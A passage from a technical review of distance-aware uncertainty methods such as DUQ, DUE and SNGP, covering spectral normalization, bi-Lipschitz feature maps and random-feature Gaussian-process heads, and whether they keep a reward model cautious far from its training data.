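A one-sided version penalises only gradients that are too steep. A constant function incurs no penalty, so this version cannot prevent collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the versions on "two moons", a dataset of two interlocking crescents. DUQ was confident only near the crescents with the two-sided penalty, but with the one-sided penalty or none, it was confident in some areas far from the data.

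They call their explanation for this "speculative". The sum of the kernel values is a single number, so its gradient at each input points in one direction. For a 28 by 28 image, the penalty leaves the other 783 directions unconstrained. In the two-variable example, a function that has slope 1 in x₁ and doesn't depend on x₂ has zero penalty.

The penalty can also conflict with the classification loss. A kernel value reaches its maximum of 1 at the class centre, where its gradient is zero, so an image that fits its class perfectly receives almost the full penalty. On FashionMNIST, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered DUQ's accuracy by half a percentage point. The AUROC for recognising handwritten digits was highest at λ = 0.05, but at λ = 1 it was 0.934, below the 0.948 reached without the penalty.

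### Spectral normalization and residual connections

DUE constrains the weights instead, as does the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues. The spectral norm of a matrix W is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of ReLU(Wx + b) is at most the spectral norm of W.

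Power iteration estimates this norm with little computation. The algorithm starts with a vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length 1. Repeating these steps turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, so |Wv| approaches the spectral norm. If W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and v starts with equal coordinates, the first three estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 3.00. Liu and colleagues found that one iteration per training step was enough.

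Given the estimate ŵ and a chosen bound c, the rule for rescaling is:

W ← (c/ŵ) W if ŵ is greater than c; otherwise W stays the same

With c = 0.95, the matrix in the example would multiply the first coordinate by 0.95 and the second by about 0.32.

This rule limits only stretching. A matrix of zeros satisfies every bound and maps all inputs to one point. Protection against collapse comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most a, with a below 1, it can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs:

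|h(x) − h(x′)| ≥ |x − x′| − |g(x) − g(x′)| ≥ (1 − a)|x − x′|

By the same reasoning, the block stretches distances by at most 1 + a. For n such blocks in a row, the factors multiply:

(1 − a)^n |x − x′| ≤ |φ(x) − φ(x′)| ≤ (1 + a)^n |x − x′|

The feature map is then bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than fixed factors. This result requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input. An appendix to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the lower factor for one block as 1/(1 + a). That cannot be right, because when g(x) = −ax the block multiplies every distance by exactly 1 − a, which is smaller than 1/(1 + a).

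The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. The table shows the factors for ten blocks.

| a | Lower factor | Upper factor | Smallest feature distance for inputs 1,000 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 349 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 57.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

With a = 0.5, inputs 1,000 units apart may have features only about one unit apart. With SNGP's default length scale of 2, a radial-basis kernel gives such a pair a similarity of 0.89, so the head would treat an input far from the training data as very close to it.

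The distance bound for reward maxima weakens in the same way. In the earlier example with 10,000 data points, every maximiser lay within 4.9 length scales of the data. If that distance is measured between features, the limit on the distance between inputs is about 14 length scales for a = 0.1 and about 5,000 for a = 0.5. These are worst cases, and a trained network may preserve distances much better.

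### The bounds used in practice

Most published image models do not satisfy the theorem's condition that a is below 1. Liu and colleagues set c to 6 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and to 10 for genetic sequences. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set it to 3 for DUE on CIFAR-10. A bound of 1 or more allows the branch g(x) = −x, which makes the block map every input to zero. The limit c also applies to each weight matrix separately, so a branch with two convolutions and c = 3 can have a Lipschitz constant of 9.

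The researchers chose these values because smaller ones reduced accuracy. A very tight bound pushes each block towards copying its input, which limits what the network can learn. DUE's experiments on one- and two-dimensional data used a bound of 0.95 and four residual layers. That bound satisfies the condition, but it guarantees only that the four layers together preserve at least 1/160,000 of the original distance.

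Batch normalization can loosen the constraint further. It subtracts the mean of each channel, divides by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale γ. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to the standard deviation. In trained wide residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found constants up to about 12, with 95% of channels above 1. If a convolution with a Lipschitz constant limited to 0.95 is followed by a batch normalization layer with a constant of 12, the two together can stretch distances by a factor of 11.4. DUE therefore rescales the batch normalization layers too, while SNGP constrains only the convolutions.

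### Fewer features than pixels

Image networks also violate the theorem's condition on dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which DUE's network reduces to 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that a function cannot be bi-Lipschitz if its output has fewer dimensions than its input.

They also sketch how to find inputs that collapse. This network is approximately linear near any image, and because it has 640 outputs, there are at least 2,432 directions in which a small step hardly changes the features. A search can take a step in one of these directions, recompute the directions and step again. After k steps of length ε, the image may have moved about kε, while its features have changed by about kε². Halving the step length and doubling the number of steps covers the same distance with half the change in features.

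Suppose, for example, that a layer downsamples an image by keeping every second pixel in each row and column. A 28 by 28 image with alternating black and white columns can then become entirely black, although its distance from a black image is 19.8 and the maximum distance between images of that size is 28. If the layer blurs the image first, the stripes turn into a uniform grey, so the striped image gives the same output as a grey image instead of a black one.

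The theorem still allows a network to preserve distances between realistic images, which vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Smith and colleagues show that residual blocks can preserve differences between two images' low spatial frequencies, which describe their broad shapes. Downsampling keeps these frequencies too. The proof requires each residual branch to have a Lipschitz constant below 1 and low frequencies to dominate the difference between the two images at every ReLU.

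They tested this on small residual networks trained on FashionMNIST. Low frequencies dominated 86% of the inputs but only about 18% to 54% of the differences inside the network. When the bound was below 1, the branches still shrank low-frequency distances in every case tested, as the lower limit on distances requires. This held in 92% to 100% of cases with a bound of 6, depending on the block, and in 86% to 100% without spectral normalization, so natural images mostly kept their low-frequency distances even with no bound.

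A deliberate search, however, found images that were far from a real image but had nearly the same features. Smith and colleagues started from the real image and took random steps, removing from each step the component that would change the distance from the original features. When they added filters that removed high frequencies after every block, the search still found such images through high-frequency changes but no longer through low-frequency ones. The filters also greatly reduced accuracy.

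Of this evidence, the search is closest to optimising against a reward model, although its target was collapse rather than reward. It shows that tests on natural images can miss failures that a search finds easily.

### Transformers

Transformers also consist of residual blocks, but limiting the size of their weight matrices does not limit how much self-attention can stretch distances between inputs. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on products of the tokens' vectors. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, t and −t, and every weight matrix is the number 1. A small change in the first token then changes its output by (2t² + 1)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It grows without limit as t increases, so self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded.

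Layer normalisation before the attention step limits the size of these values, which makes a finite constant possible. But it also causes a collapse, because it maps a vector and any positive multiple of it to practically the same output. If it comes just before the head, it removes any difference that is only in scale.

Liu and colleagues applied SNGP to BERT, an early transformer, for sorting users' requests to a chatbot. They constrained only the "pooler", a dense layer after the transformer blocks, with a bound of 0.95. They did not constrain the blocks because they found that BERT's pretraining already preserved distances well and that further constraints could harm its predictions. The pooler has no residual connection, so its bound limits how far it can stretch distances but does not prevent it from collapsing them. The network also reduces up to 32 token vectors of 768 numbers each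 to a single vector of 768, so it could not be bi-Lipschitz even if every block were. The support for SNGP on text therefore has to come from test results rather than the theorem.

### Reversible networks and direct control

Another option is a feature map that allows exact reconstruction of the input. A typical reversible layer splits its input into two parts, u and v, and outputs u and v + F(u), where F can be any network. Subtracting F(u) recovers v, so two different inputs never have identical features.

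Different inputs can still end up very close together. If F(u) = −1000u, the layer maps (0, 0) to itself and (1, 1000) to (1, 0), so two inputs about 1,000 units apart end up one unit apart. A useful guarantee must also limit how much the inverse can stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues write that reversible models can guarantee a bi-Lipschitz feature map if they avoid downsampling, but that these models need considerably more memory and can be difficult to train.

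Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, set limits for the whole function instead of each layer. They start with a network G that is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. For two chosen constants α and β, the output at x is

f(x) = argmax_y { y·x − G(y) − |y|²/2β } + αx

Here argmax_y gives the vector y that maximises the expression in braces. This function stretches every distance by a factor between α and α + β.

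In one dimension with α = 2 and β = 4, a constant G gives a maximising y of 4x, so the output is 6x. If G curves upwards very steeply, the maximising y stays close to a constant, and the output has a slope of about 2. The slope stays between 2 and 6 however training adjusts G.

These limits are also tighter than those from constraining each layer separately. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained several networks to reproduce a function with a sudden jump, with the Lipschitz constant limited to 50. Their network's constant was 99.9% of that limit, compared with 32.5% for a spectrally normalized network.

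The method must solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, and Kinoshita and Toyoizumi put the computation at roughly ten times that of an ordinary network. The basic version can also represent only gradients of convex functions, which excludes some maps that preserve every distance, such as a 90-degree rotation of the plane. A variant applies the limits only to chosen input variables. In the earlier example, a modeller could choose the medical measurement and not the planet's temperature.

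When Kinoshita and Toyoizumi used this network as DUQ's feature map, the AUROC for telling clothing from handwritten digits rose from 0.862 to 0.896. But the best version had α = 0, which sets no lower limit on feature distances, so the improvement is not evidence that a guaranteed lower limit helps.

### Distances that carry no meaning

Even a perfect bi-Lipschitz feature map would preserve distances between pixels or token vectors, which are a poor guide to meaning. A plain Gaussian process has the same problem. Liu and colleagues show that bounds on these distances still imply bounds on distance in meaning, but the implied bounds get looser in proportion to the mismatch between the two kinds of distance.

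The earlier example of handwritten digits shows the trade-off. The harmless change moved the image slightly further (2.8) than the erasure that could turn a 9 into a 4 (2.6). If the erasure should move the features ten times as far as the harmless change, the feature map's upper factor must be at least 10.8 times its lower factor. Larger mismatches require a wider range between the two factors, which permits more collapse.

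Something other than the labels has to determine which distances to preserve. Liu and colleagues suggest data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples. For instance, rotated copies of an image can teach it to ignore rotation. They expect augmentation to reflect meaning better than spectral normalization does, but only near the training data, which an optimiser may leave.

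Realistic inputs can also have a new meaning but remain close to the training data. Suppose a reward model's training data include a good answer that recommends 5 milligrams of a drug, and an optimiser finds the same answer with 50 milligrams. The two texts may differ by one token, so a smooth feature map gives them similar features. A distance-aware head would be confident about the dangerous answer, and neither its default nor its uncertainty would do much to lower the score.

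## Gaussian-process output layers on deep networks

A feature map that preserves distances helps only if the output layer responds to distance. An exact Gaussian process on the learned features would, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row per training example, and repeating this at every training step because the features change. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) avoids this by approximating the kernel with a fixed number of random cosines. Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) keeps the kernel but replaces the training set with a small number of learned points. The two approximations behave very differently far from the training data.

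### Replacing the kernel with cosines

Liu and colleagues build SNGP on an ordinary network with spectral normalization. Let h be the feature vector that enters the head, with d entries. Before training, the head draws D random vectors vⱼ, whose entries come from a standard Gaussian, and D random phases bⱼ between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed from then on. The head turns h into D cosine features:

ψⱼ(h) = s √(2/D) cos(vⱼ·h/ℓ + bⱼ)

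Here ℓ is the length scale and s² the prior variance. The score is a weighted sum of these features:

g(h) = Σ βⱼ ψⱼ(h)

Gradient descent adjusts the weights βⱼ together with the rest of the network, and a penalty on large weights serves as the prior.

The cosine features approximate a radial-basis kernel. For two feature vectors h and h′, each term of ψ(h)·ψ(h′) is proportional to 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B), where A = vⱼ·h/ℓ + bⱼ and B = vⱼ·h′/ℓ + bⱼ. The phase bⱼ appears twice in A + B, so the second cosine averages to zero over random phases. The phase cancels in A − B, leaving cos(vⱼ·(h − h′)/ℓ), whose average over Gaussian vectors vⱼ is exp(−|h − h′|²/2ℓ²). The average of ψ(h)·ψ(h′) over the random draws is therefore exactly the radial-basis kernel. A linear model on these features approximates a Gaussian process, and its computation depends on D instead of the number of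 training examples.

Liu and colleagues used 1,024 cosines for most networks and 2,048 for BERT, with a length scale of 2. They found that neither setting mattered much, probably because training can adapt the feature map to the head's length scale.

### Variance, probabilities and cost

The variance comes from a Laplace approximation, which describes the uncertainty about the weights β by a Gaussian centred on their trained values. The inverse of its covariance is the precision matrix P. For regression with a noise variance of 1,

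P = I + Σ ψ(hᵢ) ψ(hᵢ)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the training examples. SNGP accumulates this sum batch by batch in the last pass through the training data, then inverts the matrix once. The variance of a new prediction is

variance(h) = ψ(h)ᵀ P⁻¹ ψ(h)

In regression, every example counts fully in the sum. For a classifier with two classes, each term has an extra factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 for an example with p = 0.5 but about 0.001 for one with p = 0.999, so examples that the classifier already predicts confidently hardly reduce the variance.

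The table gives rough costs for a network with 640 features and 1,024 cosines.

| Step | When | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the cosine features | Every input | 655,000 |
| Compute the score | Every input | 1,024 per output |
| Add an example to P | Last training pass | 1 million |
| Invert P | Once | 1 billion |
| Compute the variance | Every test input | 1 million |

Inverting the matrix of an exact Gaussian process with a million examples would take about 10¹⁸ operations. SNGP adds few operations compared with the billions that a large image network performs on each picture.

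A classifier has to combine the score and the variance into a probability. The exact answer is the average of the softmax over all the scores that the Gaussian allows. SNGP can estimate it by sampling scores, which is cheap because only the last layer is random, or use the mean-field formula:

probabilities = softmax(g / √(1 + λ · variance)), with λ = π/8

Kristiadi and colleagues used the same approximation for their Bayesian last layer. In a two-class problem, a score of 4 with no variance gives a probability of 0.98. The probability falls to 0.87 with a variance of 9 and to 0.65 with a variance of 100. Liu and colleagues found that the approximation and sampling performed similarly.

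The formula moves every score towards zero, so it would not make a reward model cautious. With a variance of 9, it lowers a reward of 4 to 1.9 but raises a reward of −4 to −1.9, so uncertainty raises the scores of bad inputs. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation lowers both rewards.

A problem with K classes strictly requires a precision matrix with K × D rows, which is about a million rows for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues instead use one matrix of D rows for all classes and weight each example by p*(1 − p*), where p* is the highest class probability. This gives a lower bound on the covariance of each class, not the upper bound they describe, because p*(1 − p*) is always the largest of the factors pₖ(1 − pₖ). For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give factors of 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09. Using the largest factor makes the shared precision too high, which understates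 the uncertainty. A reward model has only one output, so it does not need this shortcut.

### Results on images and language

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ordinary network and an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. For the CIFAR models, the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of house numbers. For CLINC, a dataset of user requests to a chatbot, they were requests outside the chatbot's 150 services.

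| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.946 |
| | SNGP | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.960 |
| | Ensemble | 96.4% | 0.011 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.799 |
| | SNGP | 80.3% | 0.030 | 0.846 |
| | Ensemble | 82.5% | 0.041 | 0.812 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.2% | 0.032 | – |
| | SNGP | 76.1% | 0.013 | – |
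| | Ensemble | 77.9% | 0.017 | – |
| CLINC | Ordinary | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| | SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| | Ensemble | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 |

These were strong results for a single network in 2022, with almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration improved even more on images with added noise and blur. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the calibration error fell from 0.258 to 0.060, compared with 0.146 for the ensemble. The networks (a wide residual network, ResNet-50 and BERT) are small by current standards.

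On images, nearly all the benefit came from the cosine head. An otherwise ordinary network with this head had an AUROC of 0.964 on CIFAR-10, slightly above full SNGP. On CLINC, both parts contributed. The AUROC was 0.922 with spectral normalization alone, 0.941 with the cosine head alone and 0.969 with both. On a dataset of bacterial gene sequences, SNGP raised the AUROC only from 0.640 to 0.672.

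All these AUROCs use the highest softmax probability, which depends on both the scores and the variance. They show that this probability ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, but not that the mean returns to a default or that the variance rises with distance. A reward model needs at least one of these properties everywhere an optimiser can search.

### Scores that do not fade

Liu and colleagues argue that SNGP returns to its prior far from the data, as a Gaussian process does when its kernel fades with distance. This is correct for the exact radial-basis kernel, but not when the kernel is approximated with a finite number of cosines.

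When an input is far from a training example, the cosines at the two points are effectively unrelated, and ψ(h)·ψ(h′)/s² fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√D, which is 0.031 for 1,024 cosines. The exact kernel falls to this level at 2.6 length scales and to 2 × 10⁻²² at ten, but the approximation keeps fluctuating by about 0.03 at every distance. In a one-dimensional regression test by Liu and colleagues, the cosine head followed the exact Gaussian process closely except for periodic artefacts of this kind.

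These fluctuations are small at a randomly chosen point. With a single observed reward of 1 and a default of 0, a typical remote feature vector would score between −0.03 and 0.03. But a sum of cosines has some points where the fluctuations are unusually large, and an optimiser searches for those points.

For example, suppose a model has only two cosines, the observed reward is 1 at h = 0, and the score is (cos h + cos(√2·h))/2.

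| Distance from the data point | Exact kernel (length scale 1) | Two cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 31.4 | 0.000 | 0.951 |
| 75.4 | 0.000 | 0.991 |
| 182.2 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

Every finite sum of cosines comes arbitrarily close to each of its earlier values again, at arbitrarily large distances. Along a single line, adding cosines pushes these near-repeats further out, and with 1,024 cosines the distances become astronomical, but a feature vector can move in hundreds of directions at once.

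Suppose there are as many cosines as features, so D = d. Let V be the square matrix whose rows are the vectors vⱼ, which is invertible with probability 1. For any list k of whole numbers, the feature vector

h = h₀ + 2πℓ V⁻¹k

shifts the argument of each cosine by a whole number of turns. All the cosines then have exactly the same values as at h₀. If h₀ belongs to a training example, h gets the same score and the same variance, because both depend only on the cosines. Even the nearest such copies can be remote: changing one entry of k by 1 moves the vector by a median of about nine length scales. Larger entries give copies at any distance, and subtracting uncertainty cannot remove them.

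Other vectors score higher than any training example. The score can never exceed s√(2/D) Σ|βⱼ|, which it reaches when every cosine is 1 or −1 with the same sign as its weight. This condition is again a set of D linear equations in d unknowns, so for D = d some feature vector almost surely satisfies it. With one observed reward of 1 and no noise, the score is

g(h) = Σ cⱼ cos(vⱼ·h/ℓ + bⱼ) / Σ cⱼ²

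where cⱼ is the value of the jth cosine at the observed input. Across random phases, |cⱼ| averages 2/π and cⱼ² averages 1/2. The largest possible score is therefore about 4/π, or 1.27, which is 27% above the only reward in the data. The exact Gaussian process would never exceed 1 here.

If there are fewer features (d) than cosines (D), the equations can still align d of the cosines. If these are the ones with the largest weights, and the others average out to about zero, the score is (4/π) sin(πd/2D). For the wide residual network, with 640 features and 1,024 cosines, this is 1.06, and the direct solution of the equations is typically about 21 length scales from the data. For BERT, with 768 features and 2,048 cosines, the score is 0.71. A more thorough search could find higher scores in both cases. Using many more cosines than features makes high scores harder to find, but the precision matrix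 grows with the square of D and would have 268 million entries with 16,384 cosines.

ResNet-50 instead has more features (2,048) than cosines (1,024), so at least 1,024 independent directions in feature space are perpendicular to every vⱼ. Moving any distance along them changes no cosine, so the score and the variance stay exactly the same.

A network may not be able to produce such feature vectors. Inputs with limited ranges, such as pixels, give features of limited size. Layer normalisation before the head, an option in SNGP, also fixes the length of the feature vector. For 768 features with a standard deviation of 1, that length is about 28, or 14 length scales at the default setting, which still leaves room for remote peaks. Features that follow a ReLU cannot be negative, but this does not rule out the exact copies, because the copies form a regular grid that extends in every direction.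 The strongest restriction is probably the feature map, which may produce only a thin, curved part of the feature space. Only a search through a trained network could show whether that part contains any of the peaks.

### Uncertainty that shrinks without nearby data

Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a second weakness in SNGP when they compared it with DUE. They trained both on a one-dimensional function with two clusters of data and a gap between them, first with 1,000 points and then with 1 million from the same distribution. With 1,000 points, SNGP's uncertainty interval was wide in the gap. With 1 million, it was as narrow there as in the clusters, although the gap still contained no data. DUE's interval in the gap was similar in both cases.

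This happens because SNGP's head has a finite number of weights, and the same 1,024 weights determine the score everywhere. Enough data in one place eventually fix all of them, which also fixes the prediction in the gap. An exact Gaussian process doesn't have this limitation, since it can always change its prediction in an empty region without affecting the fit elsewhere.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. If the training examples spread their cosine features evenly over all D directions, the variance at a typical point is

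s² / (1 + n s²/(D τ²))

for n examples with noise variance τ². With s² = τ² = 1 and 1,024 cosines, the variance is 0.51 for 1,000 examples and 0.001 for 1 million, wherever the point lies. A penalty of two standard deviations would shrink from 1.42 to 0.06. Real features concentrate in fewer directions, so the variance falls more slowly in the others, but it keeps falling as long as each direction receives some data. By contrast, adding data hardly affects the variance of an exact Gaussian process five length scales away.

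This problem would affect a reward model more than a classifier if its developers train it by regression on ratings, because every rating adds fully to the precision. The problem also means that developers have to adjust the size of the penalty as they collect more data.

For large tasks such as ImageNet, Liu and colleagues compute the precision matrix as a moving average over batches, by multiplying the old matrix by 0.999 and adding 0.001 times the sum for the new batch. The matrix then settles near the contribution of a single batch, so the variance no longer shrinks as the dataset grows. However, the variance now depends on the batch size.

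Liu and colleagues also tune the kernel's amplitude, which sets the overall scale of the variance, by fitting predictions on held-out familiar data. The chosen values range from 0.001 for gene sequences to 20 for CIFAR-10. They report that the amplitude has little effect on the recognition of unfamiliar inputs, since rescaling every variance does not change their order. But a lower confidence bound combines the reward and the penalty, so their relative scale determines where its maximum lies, and familiar data give little information about the right scale far from that data.

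### Inducing points

DUE approximates the training set and leaves the kernel alone. Its head has m inducing points z₁ to zₘ, which are locations in feature space, along with a Gaussian distribution for the function's values at those locations. Let K be the table of kernel values between inducing points, and k(h) the list of kernel values between h and each of them. If the values at the inducing points have mean a and covariance S, the prediction is

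mean(h) = μ + k(h)ᵀ K⁻¹ (a − μ)

variance(h) = s² − k(h)ᵀ K⁻¹ (K − S) K⁻¹ k(h)

where μ is the default. With a radial-basis kernel, every entry of k(h) tends to zero as h moves away from all the inducing points. The mean then tends to μ and the variance to s², however many examples the model has seen. The earlier bound on the distance between a reward maximum and the data also applies, with inducing points in place of training inputs.

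Training starts by passing 1,000 random examples through the network. A clustering algorithm groups their features, and the centres of the clusters become the first inducing points. The average distance between the features becomes the first length scale. Gradient descent then adjusts the inducing points, their values a and S, the default, the length scale, the noise and the feature map together. It maximises

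Σ E[log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ))] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is larger when the model fits the labels better. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q, the learned distribution of the inducing values, and p, their distribution under the prior. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log probability of the labels under the exact model.

In RBF-DQN, centres far from the training actions could have any value. The divergence term prevents the same problem with inducing points. An inducing point far from the training features hardly affects the fit, so the divergence term moves its distribution back to the prior. At the optimum, such a point therefore neither adds reward nor reduces uncertainty.

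Having too few inducing points can make DUE overly cautious, because it treats any group of training examples far from all of them as unfamiliar. Ten points were enough on CIFAR-10, since the network gathers each class's features into a cluster. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried up to 1,000 points and found no significant change in accuracy, which stayed between 95.4% and 95.6%. Rewards for varied text have no such classes and may need many more points.

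Liu and colleagues are less favourable towards variational Gaussian processes, the family that includes DUE's head. In their one-dimensional test, a variational model's mean stayed negative both between the two clusters and beyond them, instead of returning to the prior mean of zero. They attribute this to the positions of the inducing points and add that newer variational methods may solve the problem. The formula for the mean suggests another possible cause. A model that learns its default, as DUE does, returns to that value, which may well be negative. A length scale that grows during training could also keep the mean from returning within the tested range. Liu and colleagues say the example was not meant to show that random features are better.

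### Comparing the two heads

In van Amersfoort and colleagues' tests, DUE and SNGP both took about as long to train as an ordinary network. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 107 seconds with DUE and 103 with a softmax head. DUE's computation per example grows with the square of the number of inducing points, so using hundreds would still be practical. DUE detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.958 and classified CIFAR-10 with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 0.940 and 96.0% for SNGP. But Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP with the same type of network, so SNGP's score varied between the two groups about as much as it differed from DUE's.

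SNGP has an advantage over DUE when there are many classes, because DUE has a separate Gaussian process for each class, with its own default and length scale. Liu and colleagues consider such methods too computationally demanding for ImageNet. A reward model has only one output, so it avoids this extra computation.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUE on regression, which is closer to reward modelling. The task was to predict how much a treatment would help each of about 750 infants in a health programme. When the model referred a random 10% of cases to an expert, its average error on the rest was 0.91. When it instead referred the 10% with the highest variance, the error fell to 0.48. With the same change, the error of an ensemble of five networks fell from 1.14 to 0.76. The variance therefore identified many of the bad predictions, although no optimiser was searching for them.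 The comparison did not include SNGP.

SNGP's default is zero, so a developer has to subtract a suitable constant from the rewards before training, whereas DUE learns its default from the data. In the earlier example with rewards of −2 and −1, the default that makes the two rewards most probable is −1.5, which moves the maximum from about x = 2.8 back to about x = 1.54. A learned default will usually be below the best reward, as it is here. But it reflects the average training example, which may be much better than the average unfamiliar input. A developer who expects this can fix the default at a lower value.

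SNGP fixes the length scale and lets the network adapt, while DUE learns it. With a longer length scale, the output returns to the default farther from the training data, so a developer who wants to guarantee that return within a given distance in feature space needs an upper limit on the learned length scale.

| Head | Mean far from the data | Uncertainty far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | Returns to the default | Rises to the prior value |
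| SNGP | Usually near the default, with remote peaks | Often rises, but shrinks as data accumulate |
| DUE | Returns to a learned default | Rises to the prior value |

When DUE is used as a reward head, its mean decays and its variance grows with distance from the training data in feature space. SNGP guarantees neither, though both may hold for most inputs in ordinary use. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to flag unusual inputs, but an optimiser could find reward maxima among the exceptions.

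### Variants and assessments from 2026

Recent work still builds on SNGP's cosine head. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) uses it to predict a particle accelerator's dynamic aperture, the region in which particles stay on stable paths. The model adds a second random term for noise that varies between inputs. According to the paper, the cosine layer ensures distance awareness, but the head still has a finite number of cosines and therefore both weaknesses. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) moves random features into a transformer's attention layers and uses SNGP as a baseline.

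SNGP has outperformed alternatives in several tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained models to classify white blood cells or protein plaques, then tested them on images from other datasets. SNGP spread its probabilities more evenly over the classes on these unfamiliar images than an ordinary network did.

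*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares uncertainty estimates with the extra error expected from limited data. A noise-aware version of SNGP had a correlation of 0.65 with this error, much higher than that of deep kernel learning, on which DUE is based. The difference may come from the spectral normalization that constrains SNGP's feature map rather than from the cosines. Adding spectral normalization to four other methods raised their correlations by 0.10 to 0.11.

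The July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls SNGP one of the strongest single-model methods. It rates SNGP as medium to high at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, and DUQ, DDU and DUE as high. The SNGP rating relies mainly on Liu and colleagues' own results.

In an independent benchmark of 23 methods under a common protocol, however, SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in all four of these tests (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026, *probly*).

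| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Similar to the training data | 0.777 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | Very different | 0.779 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar to the training data | 0.872 | 0.847 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.912 | 0.884 |

For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 20 epochs. This may have put SNGP at a disadvantage, because the pretraining had not included SNGP's constraint or head. This cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results, since those networks were trained from scratch.

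SNGP also did badly when Hofman and colleagues used its uncertainty to decide which examples to label next. On a dataset of printed capital letters described by numerical features, its accuracy averaged 28.6% over the rounds of labelling, while an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples averaged 93.4%. The large gap suggests that SNGP failed to learn the task under these settings, whichever examples it received. Liu and colleagues had recommended tuning the spectral bound and the kernel amplitude for each new dataset, so a shared protocol may understate SNGP's performance. A developer who adds an SNGP head to a reward model would face the same tuning problem.

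## How well distance-aware networks recognise unfamiliar inputs

Most evidence for distance-aware networks comes from the researchers who designed them. Independent comparisons are less favourable and often disagree with one another, partly because they measure different things, and a network's uncertainty can be useful for one purpose but nearly useless for another.

### What the tests measure

The usual score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the AUROC, the fraction of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input in which the unfamiliar one has the higher uncertainty. Suppose three familiar inputs have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar input has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Raising the 0.9 to 900 would not change this result, because only the order counts.

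Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a classifier makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. If it makes another ten with a confidence of 0.6 and six are right, the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is the average gap over all predictions, here 0.1.

This error cannot be computed for methods that return a number other than a probability, such as DDU's feature density. Researchers can instead check whether wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than right ones, which gives a second kind of AUROC. This is a looser standard. If every right prediction has a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the AUROC is a perfect 1, though the wrong predictions are far too confident. For a reward model with an uncertainty penalty, detecting errors is probably more relevant than detecting unfamiliar inputs,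 since the penalty helps only if uncertainty is higher where the predicted reward is more wrong.

### Gradual shift

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) compared six single-network methods, including DUQ, SNGP and DDU, with an ordinary softmax classifier, an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction with random units switched off. They trained the models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then measured error detection, which they call "calibration", on test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. They also tested how well the CIFAR-10 models detected unfamiliar images.

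| Method | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar: house numbers | Unfamiliar: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.782 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
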